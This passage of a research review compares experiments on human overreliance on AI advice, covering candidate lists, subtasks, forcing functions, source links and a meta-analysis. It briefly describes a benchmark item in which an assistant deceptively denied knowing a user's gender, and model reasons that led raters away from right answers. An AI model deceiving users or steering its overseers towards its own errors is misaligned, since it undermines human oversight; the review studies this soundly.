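4. Gemini either splits up whatever is still unresolved or combines the answers into a final response for the person to review.

In Xu and colleagues' version, the model sometimes split the wrong problem into subtasks. Given a conversation about gardening, it produced questions about gardening and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Shi and colleagues therefore had Gemini explain how each subtask related to the goal.

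### More agreement with the models, right or wrong

Both forms of help made people's answers more like the model's. The figures are for committees of three, and the approximate ones follow from the reported percentages:

| Committee | Right where the model was wrong | Right where the model was right | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, compared with Sonnet | 36.7% | about 76% | 62.5% |
| With Sonnet's candidate lists | 20.6% | about 84% | 61.7% |
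| Alone, compared with Gemini | 36.2% | about 78% | 62.5% |
| With Gemini's subtasks | 21.8% | about 89% | 64.5% |

Candidate lists barely changed overall accuracy, but they reduced people's ability to correct the model by around two-fifths. This also lowered the best possible score from choosing between Sonnet's answers and people's, from 78% with unassisted people to about 72% with candidate lists.

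On the test items, committees with subtasks scored 66.5%, ahead of Gemini (64.9%) and unassisted committees (64.6%). This is complementary performance with Gemini, and the lead over Gemini is statistically significant. But Sonnet alone scored 67.0%. The lead over Gemini came from CulturalBench, and across the other seven datasets the committees with subtasks were about one point behind Gemini.

These comparisons are weaker than those in a randomised experiment. The researchers collected each condition in a separate Prolific study and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. On SafeAgentBench, all the unassisted judgements came from just 11 people. Because each form of help used a different model, the results can't establish which form is better. The ratings aren't public, so outsiders can't check the analysis. Still, drops of 16 and 14 points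 with two different methods are too large to be explained by chance, and the groups would have to differ considerably to produce them.

The table also doesn't measure overreliance directly, because it sorts items by the answer each model gave when working alone, which could differ from the advice people saw. This mattered most on FACTS, where the models could search the web when working alone but not when helping people. Candidate lists lowered people's accuracy there by 26 points. Excluding FACTS, people with lists would have scored about one point higher than people without them.

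### Which reply did the user prefer?

Attune is the closest of the eight tasks to sentiment labelling, because people have to work out from a text what someone felt or wanted. Its material comes from *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), which collected 200 conversations between 11 adults in the United States and anonymised chatbots, on subjects from hobbies to breakups. Afterwards, for every turn, the participants told the chatbot what they would have preferred, and it wrote a second reply. They then wrote their own reply and compared the three in pairs.

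Shi and colleagues turned 800 of these comparisons into items. Each shows a user's message and two replies, and the right answer is the reply the user preferred. The answer key therefore reflects individual taste, mostly that of three participants who supplied 128 of the 200 conversations. When one of the replies was their own, participants also had an obvious reason to prefer it.

On the 412 test items, the results were poor for everyone:

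| Who chose the reply | Matched the user's preference |
|---|---|
| People alone | 46.1% |
| People with Sonnet's candidate lists | 50.2% |
| People with Gemini's subtasks | 44.7% |
| Gemini alone | 48.8% |
| Sonnet alone | 53.4% |
| Perfect selector between people alone and Sonnet | 70.4% |

Guessing would give 50%, which is within the 95% interval for people alone (41% to 51%). The selector's 70.4% is weak evidence of what people know, despite the large opportunity it seems to show, because if two people flipped coins, at least one of them would be right 75% of the time.

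People and Sonnet disagreed on 170 items. Where the two replies were nearly identical, people were right 42 times and Sonnet 25 times. On the other pairs, Sonnet was right 75 times and people 28 times. Sonnet's advantage on those other pairs is far too large to be chance. People's advantage on the near-identical pairs is only borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05), though they also beat Gemini on such pairs, by 38 to 25. Using people for near-identical pairs and Sonnet for the rest would have scored about 57.5%, four points better than Sonnet alone. This rule is based on a pattern found in these same items, so it would need testing on new ones.

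One item shows why the task is hard. A user asked whether studies had found harmful effects of music on hormones. Both replies made the same four points, but reply A ended by asking whether these resembled what the user had seen in a movie, while reply B added a generic introduction and conclusion. The user preferred A, and so did all three unassisted raters. Sonnet's list included B's introduction and conclusion as strengths and A's seemingly out-of-place question about a movie as a weakness. All three raters who saw the list chose B. Gemini's pre-filled answers were that the user hadn't mentioned a movie, that A contained an irrelevant reference and that B was better overall. All three raters who saw these answers also chose B.

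The user had presumably mentioned the movie earlier in the conversation, but the items leave that part out. Choosing B was reasonable given what the assisted raters could see. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch with the user's preference doesn't prove faulty reasoning.

Missing context is probably only part of the problem. Lubrano and colleagues gave models the conversation up to each reply, but Sonnet 4.6 predicted only 51.2% of preferences correctly, and the best of their 11 models predicted 64.6%. Three outside annotators who read full transcripts of seven conversations scored between 50% and 72%. Some people may therefore be good at predicting preferences, but seven conversations are too few to tell. A product review usually contains most of what a reader needs, so accuracy on Attune is a poor guide to accuracy on sentiment. How people responded to the candidate lists is more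 relevant.

### Why people passed over the right answer

Attune items have only two replies to choose from, so whenever Sonnet's top candidate was wrong, the other one was right. Yet among raters who picked a listed candidate in these cases, only 16% picked the right one. On Liar's Bench, the figure was 11%. Unassisted committees were right on about 36% of the Attune items that Sonnet got wrong when working alone. The two sets of items aren't identical, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the lists led people away from answers they would have found themselves.

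Sonnet's reasons often revealed which answer it favoured, even with the candidates shuffled and the confidence scores hidden. In one Liar's Bench item, an assistant had given an answer that assumed the user was male, then claimed to have no information about the user's gender, which the answer key counts as deceptive. Sonnet's list described the claim as truthful and introduced the case for deception with "one could argue". All three unassisted raters recognised the deception, but two of the three who saw the list missed it. The researchers picked this example for the size of the effect, so it can't be used to estimate how often such lists mislead people.

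The subtasks could steer people in a similar way. On CulturalBench, Gemini had pre-filled 96% of them, and 86.5% of sessions had no blanks. People mostly reviewed the model's work, though they were supposed to supply the parts it couldn't do. In another Attune item, Gemini's pre-filled answers favoured the wrong reply, and all three raters chose it even though they spent between one and six minutes on the item, compared with at most 80 seconds for raters working alone.

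Other lists of labels have worked better. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered randomised experiment in which one task was to choose among ten emotions for a Reddit comment. The model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time. Some participants always saw the model's three most likely labels. Others saw a list whose length depended on the model's uncertainty and averaged 2.5 labels. Neither list ranked the labels or gave reasons. People were significantly more accurate with the variable lists than with the fixed ones, on this task and on two others.

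Readers can infer from a short list of labels that the model is fairly sure, and from a long one that it isn't. Shi and colleagues hid the confidence scores to make people less deferential, but this also removed a cue about when to doubt the model. With only two labels, a list of varying length would work much like the adaptive explanations for beer and book reviews, which brought no measurable gain. The benefit may therefore depend on having many labels to narrow down.

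### Rules for choosing between people and the model

Shi and colleagues tested hybridisation on 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-model pairing. For each, they tried up to three rules: take the more confident partner's answer, use the human answer when the model's confidence is below a threshold, or predict from both confidence scores which partner is more likely to be right. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single partner.

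Some small gains don't show in the average. Across all the test items, the best rule for combining Sonnet with unassisted committees scored 68.0%, a statistically significant improvement on Sonnet's 67.0%. This is complementary performance, but the gain is only about one of the 12 points that a perfect selector would add. On Attune, none of these rules beat Sonnet alone.

The confidence scores were again the main obstacle. A randomly chosen right answer from Sonnet had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 68% for Gemini and 50% by chance. On the robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times to 39 unsafe requests that people had correctly refused. A rule based on how consistently each partner answers kept Sonnet's answer in all 39 cases, because ties went to the model.

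Giving people help first didn't make the rules work better. People who had worked through Gemini's subtasks were more confident, so the rule used their answers more often, but the combined accuracy was 0.5 points lower than with unassisted people (95% interval −1.7 to +0.6). For items where the model is confidently wrong, Shi and colleagues suggest trying evidence without a verdict, the display that worked best for Jain and colleagues.

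## Why people accept wrong advice, and how the experiments compare

When a model is wrong, showing people its reasons often makes them less likely to notice. One possible cause is anchoring, where people start from the first answer they see and don't move far enough from it. Someone who sees "positive" before reading the invented beer review may take it for praise with a small complaint attached. People may also take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the model is reliable, and never examine the reasons. Or they may be saving effort, which is sensible if checking would take more effort than the likely benefit justifies.

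These accounts suggest different remedies. If people anchor on the advice, they should form their own view before they see it. If explanations impress people regardless of their content, an answer without one may be safer. If people accept advice to save effort, making checking quicker or right answers more valuable should help.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that language models write fluently and confidently even when they are wrong, and that readers can mistake this style for reliability. They also note that researchers generally regard overreliance as unintentional. This fits the effort account, since people can avoid effort without consciously deciding to.

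### Making people think before they see the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions in *To Trust or to Think*. The term comes from medicine, where a checklist or a required pause can make a doctor reconsider a diagnosis.

For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each time from about ten options. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another one.

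Some participants worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some of them also saw a confidence score when the AI was unsure. Under the three forcing functions, people either made their own choice first and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The analysis covers 199 people from Mechanical Turk, each of whom worked under two conditions.

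| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right where the AI was right (calculated) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions reduced overreliance by 16 points, and people corrected more than three times as many of the AI's errors. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also seem to have done slightly worse where the AI was right. A gain of 19 points where the AI is wrong and a loss of 5 where it is right would raise overall accuracy for models that are right less than about 79% of the time, by the same break-even calculation used for counterarguments. That threshold is better than the 60% to 64% for two-sided explanations, but it is a rough estimate because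 the 5-point loss comes from rounded averages.

Neither kind of help brought people up to the AI's accuracy of 75%. People with immediate explanations scored 19 points below the AI, which Buçinca and colleagues partly blame on overreliance. Overreliance accounts for about half of the gap, because these people would have scored about 66% if they had handled the AI's errors as well as unassisted people did. The rest of the gap remains because, in about 21 of every 100 meals, they answered wrongly when the AI was right.

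In-Mind's magazine article *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people may override accurate systems because they want to contribute, underestimate the system's accuracy, or trust human judgement more than a machine's. The meal experiment can't confirm these motives, and people may have spoiled some answers through carelessness. But when a model is far more accurate than people, reducing overreliance may not be enough for the team to beat the model.

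The forcing functions had other drawbacks. The waiting version added 30 seconds to each meal. People rated the forcing functions as more complex than the immediate explanations (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) and liked and trusted them slightly less, though not significantly. Participants who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

Forcing functions mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, they raised the share of this group who chose the best replacement from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the increase from 3% to 6% was not significant. The people who enjoy such work were also the ones who liked the forcing designs significantly less than the simpler displays.

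These results fit the anchoring account, but they also fit other explanations. Only one of the three versions made people commit to an answer first, and it did not differ significantly from the other two. All three gave people a chance to think, so the extra thought may have mattered more than the missing anchor. Everyone who worked with the AI could also see an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explanations increased overreliance.

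### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's advice against the likely benefit. On this view, explanations failed in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much work as doing the task alone.

To test this, they used mazes, which they could make harder by enlarging them. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI recommended the right one 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the recommended exit. When the recommendation was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake. They avoided two-label tasks such as sentiment because someone guessing at random would match half of the wrong advice anyway.

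The five experiments had 731 participants in total. The reported effects appear to be on a log-odds scale, so they can be converted to changes in the odds of accepting a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, highlighting the path cut those odds by a factor of about 5.7 compared with showing the recommendation alone (95% interval 2.4 to 16). The reduction was by a factor of about 2.5 in medium mazes and 1.2 in small ones, but neither reduction was clearly different from no effect.

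The evidence that explanations reduce overreliance in hard mazes is much stronger than the evidence that they make no difference in easy ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that explanations don't affect overreliance on easy tasks, but their interval for the small mazes rules out very little, since it runs from a roughly fivefold increase in the odds of overreliance to a ninefold reduction.

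The second experiment replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right". People who saw these were more likely to accept a wrong exit than people who saw the path, and about as likely as people who had no explanation. This counts against the competence account, at least for mazes, because a long explanation that was hard to check didn't make people trust the AI more. In a small follow-up, the researchers coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 participants who saw this accepted a wrong exit, although each faced only about three.

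The effort account also predicts that people will check more when right answers are worth more. Suppose a model is right with probability *p*, a check would catch and correct an error with probability *d*, and a right answer is worth *v*. Leaving aside the risk of wrongly rejecting good advice, a check that costs *k* is worth making when

(1 − *p*)·*d*·*v* > *k*

In the fourth experiment, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of one cent or 50 cents per right answer. With *p* = 0.8 and a check that always works, checking the AI's answer gains an expected 0.2 cents or 10 cents. At the study's basic rate of $4 for 20 minutes, that would pay for about 0.6 or 30 seconds of checking. Participants didn't know the AI's accuracy and presumably didn't calculate this, but the larger bonus cut the odds of accepting a wrong exit by a factor of about 2.5 (1.5 to 4.3).

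By contrast, a bonus did not reduce overreliance in Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment. People earned it only if at least 80% of their ratings were right, so correcting one more error earned nothing extra for anyone far from that threshold. Each rating also took nearly two and a half minutes on average. The two results therefore fit the effort account, but the tasks differ too much for the comparison to confirm it.

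The last experiment measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants could earn 100 credits for doing a maze with only the recommendation, or fewer credits for doing it with an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. People valued explanations most in the conditions where the explanations tended to be most useful. With the expert's highlights on beer and book reviews, by contrast, people had preferred a display that didn't improve their accuracy.

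Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that Bansal and colleagues' reviews were too easy to label alone, and that their written arguments about law-school questions were too hard to check. This is plausible for the reviews, which took people about 17 seconds each. But the explanations also differ in how well they expose mistakes. A maze path that goes through a wall proves that the recommendation is wrong, while the highlighted word "gorgeous" doesn't show whether a beer review is positive. Highlights would save people more time on longer reviews, but they would be no better for checking the model's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to highlights that show only which words influenced a model.

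### Sources and contradictions in a language model's answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) varied what came with a language model's answer. In a preregistered experiment, 308 people from Prolific each answered eight two-option factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly.

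An assistant called Theta answered half of each person's questions correctly. Its answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. GPT-4o had written the explanations for whichever answer the researchers specified. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Overall accuracy (calculated) |
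|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, as the competence account predicts. People rated the justification at about 5.5 out of 7 whether the answer was right or wrong. However, the explanations may have persuaded people by their content rather than their mere presence.

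Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which helps to separate these possibilities. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Some of them must therefore have read the explanations critically, but most still agreed with an answer its own explanation refuted. The comparison rests on three questions, and the researchers didn't create the contradictions deliberately, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

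Sources worked better. Without an explanation, they lowered people's agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right ones by 6. The effect on agreement differed significantly between right and wrong answers (p = 0.002), although Kim and colleagues do not list the 6-point rise among their significant effects. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers by almost 9 points, which cancelled most of the 10-point drop.

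The main drawback of sources was that they slowed people down, by about 11 seconds per question when the answer was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong. People also became more confident, even when they accepted a wrong answer.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% for those who had no links. People spent about a minute longer on a question when they opened links, so the effort account could explain why so few did. But it can't easily explain why people who opened a link still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, even though the linked pages were mostly accurate and relevant.

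People chose whether to open links, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. The experiment also had no unassisted group. Most people in the pilot had got these questions wrong on their own, so the 78.2% agreement with wrong answers greatly overstates the influence of the advice.

### Choosing which reasons to show

The researchers behind *From Text to Trust* tried a different remedy after finding that GPT-4's analyses made no significant difference to people's predictions of income and reoffending. Each analysis explained how one fact about a person, such as their education, supported the AI's prediction. Seven or eight of these at once may have been too many to absorb, so the researchers built an algorithm to select the useful ones:

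1. It learns from earlier participants' reactions how each analysis is likely to change someone's decision.
2. It predicts what a person would decide without help and combines that with the AI's recommendation into a target answer.
3. It shows the analysis that should do most to move the person towards the target, and stops when no remaining analysis would help.

If the target differs from the recommendation, the algorithm tries to make the person doubt the AI. GPT-4 wrote every analysis to support the recommendation, so the algorithm presumably creates doubt by picking an unconvincing one.

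In a second experiment, people who saw the selected analyses made significantly more accurate final decisions, relied less on wrong advice and had less to read than people who saw the analyses in other ways. The remedy needs records of how earlier users behaved on the same kind of task, and it steers people towards a combined answer that the algorithm has already worked out. In the researchers' tests, these combined answers were generally more accurate than either the person's or the AI's. Unless a person has to make the decision, it would be simpler to use the combined answer directly.

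### The average across 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

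| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
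| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, people did better with AI help, but the teams did worse than the better partner alone. Individual scores in the beer experiment had a standard deviation of roughly 7 points, so on that scale the teams would be nearly 5 points ahead of unassisted people and almost 2 points behind the better partner.

The results behind these averages varied widely, and almost 98% of the variation in the comparison with the better partner came from real differences rather than sampling error. Teams did much better when people were more accurate than the AI. Part of this pattern comes from the comparison itself, because someone who ignores all advice will match the better partner when people are better but fall short when the AI is better. But ignoring advice can't explain why teams beat people by 0.46 when people were the more accurate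 partner.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment with two tasks, classifying bird images and spotting fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on both. People identified 81% of birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI. On the reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. These results fit the explanation, but people may also have gained more on the bird images because their errors overlapped less with the AI's.

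Across experiments, explanations and confidence scores didn't significantly affect how well teams did. The experiments also differed in their tasks, models and participants, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than randomly assigning explanations within one task. Average accuracy can also stay the same if people accept more wrong advice but reject less correct advice, or the reverse.

Another limitation is that Vaccaro and colleagues didn't account for how many items each experiment used when they gave more weight to results that varied less across participants. Some experiments used 500 images and others only 15, so results from experiments with few items could count as more precise than they are. The experiments also date from before mid-2023, so few can have involved the language models that people use now.

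Only three of the experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect, compared with the better of the two working alone, was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87. The pooled experiments therefore provide a good deal of evidence about people who make the final decision after seeing advice, but almost none about dividing up the work.

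### The experiments side by side

The table compares the main cases. Where researchers reported accuracy on the items used in the experiment, the table gives that figure. The last column shows how often people were right when the model was wrong, first without help and then with it, unless the entry gives another comparison.

| Experiment and task | Model / people alone | Share of model errors | Help | Did the team beat both? | Model errors corrected |
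|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, beer reviews | 84% / 82% | 16% | Prediction, confidence, highlights | Yes (88%; 89% without highlights) | Fewer with highlights than without |
| Bansal and colleagues, book reviews | 84% / 88% | 16% | Prediction, confidence, highlights | Probably (91%; 90% without highlights) | Slightly more with highlights than without |
| Bansal and colleagues, law-school questions | 65% / 67% (pilot) | 35% | Prediction, confidence, written arguments | Yes | Fewer with one-sided arguments than without |
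| Schmidt and Biessmann, film reviews | 87% / 78% | about 13% | Highlights without the prediction | Probably not (85%) | 66% → 38% (estimated) |
| Zafar and colleagues, film reviews | 92% / 87% | about 8% | Highlighted words or sentences | No (84% at best) | Not reported |
| Lai and colleagues, film reviews | 50% / not measured | 50% | Prediction, filtered highlights | Unknown (82%) | 56% → 69%, against unfiltered highlights |
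| Si and colleagues, claims | 78% / 59% | 22% | One-sided explanation | No (74%) | 49% → 35% |
| Si and colleagues, claims | 78% / 59% | 22% | Two-sided explanation, no verdict | No (69%) | 49% → 56% |
| Reingold and colleagues, hotel reviews | 60% / 61% | 40% | Prediction, second model's dissent | No | More than with one-sided highlights |
| Palod and colleagues, science problems | 50% / not measured | 50% | Arguments for and against the answer | Unknown | 46% → 53% rejected, against answer alone |
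| Wang and colleagues, news excerpts | 49% / 47% | 51% | Label and explanation | No (47%) | 26% → 18% |
| Jain and colleagues, uncertain sentences | 61% / 67% | 40% | Evidence without a verdict | Yes (73%) | 62% → 64% |
| Jain and colleagues, uncertain sentences | 61% / 67% | 40% | Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Not reliably (70%) | 62% → 45% |
| Xu and colleagues, uncertain questions | 38% / 28% | 62% | Two likely answers with reasons | Not clearly (38%) | Up 5 points, not significant |
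| Shi and colleagues, oversight tasks | 65% / 63% | 35% | Sonnet's candidate lists | No (62%) | 37% → 21% |
| Shi and colleagues, oversight tasks | 65% / 65% | 35% | Gemini's subtasks | Yes, narrowly (67%) | 36% → 22% |
| Buçinca and colleagues, meals | 75% / 42% | 25% | Explanation shown immediately | No (56%) | 49% → 8% |
| Buçinca and colleagues, meals | 75% / 42% | 25% | Forcing functions | No (57%) | 49% → 27% |
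| Vasconcelos and colleagues, large mazes | 80% / 84% (pilot, all sizes) | 20% | Highlighted path | Not tested | More than with the prediction alone |
| Kim and colleagues, factual questions | 50% / under 50% (pilot) | 50% | Links to sources | Unknown (53%) | 22% → 32%, against answer alone |
| Cited by Vaccaro and colleagues, birds | 73% / 81% | 27% | Prediction, some notes on AI accuracy | Yes (90%) | Not reported |
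| Cited by Vaccaro and colleagues, hotel reviews | 73% / 55% | 27% | Prediction, some notes on AI accuracy | No (69%) | Not reported |

Eighteen rows let us compare the team with both people alone and the model alone. In ten of them, unassisted people were more accurate than the model or at most three points behind it, and six of those ten teams beat both, counting the book reviews. In the other eight, people were more than three points behind, and no team clearly beat both. This agrees with the pooled results. But nobody set the three-point limit in advance, and several rows share participants or items, so the count is only a rough guide.

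Similar accuracy does not guarantee that a team will beat both the people and the model working alone. People and the model were about equally accurate on the disputed hotel reviews and the news excerpts, but neither team beat both. Similar accuracy isn't strictly necessary either. The team in Hemmer and colleagues' house-price experiment succeeded without it, though people there had a photograph that the model lacked.

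Successful teams also tended to have some indication of where the model might be wrong. On the beer and book reviews, participants saw a confidence score, and most of the model's errors had low scores. Jain and colleagues used confidence to choose which sentences people should judge. Showing people the score alongside the model's verdict on those sentences didn't help. The scores were all between 0.50 and 0.62, so they could do little to separate good advice from bad.

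Bansal and colleagues' participants also had reviews with a clear sentiment, feedback after every review, and a bonus for beating the model. Every group that had help had all three, plus the confidence score, so any of these could have contributed to the gain.

A team can beat both partners without getting better at catching the model's mistakes, as happened with Gemini's subtasks. Reingold and colleagues' dissenting model reduced overreliance but did not lift the team above either partner. The choice of help therefore depends on whether the aim is the highest overall accuracy or a check on the model's errors.

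Compared with working alone, people corrected the fewest errors when they saw a finished answer with reasons for it, as with the meals, the one-sided explanations of claims and the full fact-checks. They generally did better when they saw something that could count against the answer, such as selected quotations, links or a path through a wall. Hiding the model's answer can't fully explain the difference, because links reduced agreement with Theta's wrong answers even though those answers stayed on the screen. Hiding the answer also isn't enough if the explanation reveals it, as the highlighted words in the film reviews did.

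The effect of the AI's verdict is hard to separate from the effect of its reasons. Si and colleagues removed the verdict when they added an opposing argument, and Jain and colleagues left both the verdict and the reasoning out of their evidence display.

The share of model errors ranged from about 8% to 62% and showed no clear relation to success. But none of the comparisons in the table varied the error rate while keeping the task and the help the same, so they can't show how it affects people's willingness to check. Improvements found when the model was wrong half the time might shrink with a model that is right 95% of the time, where people would have to check 20 recommendations, on average, to find one mistake.
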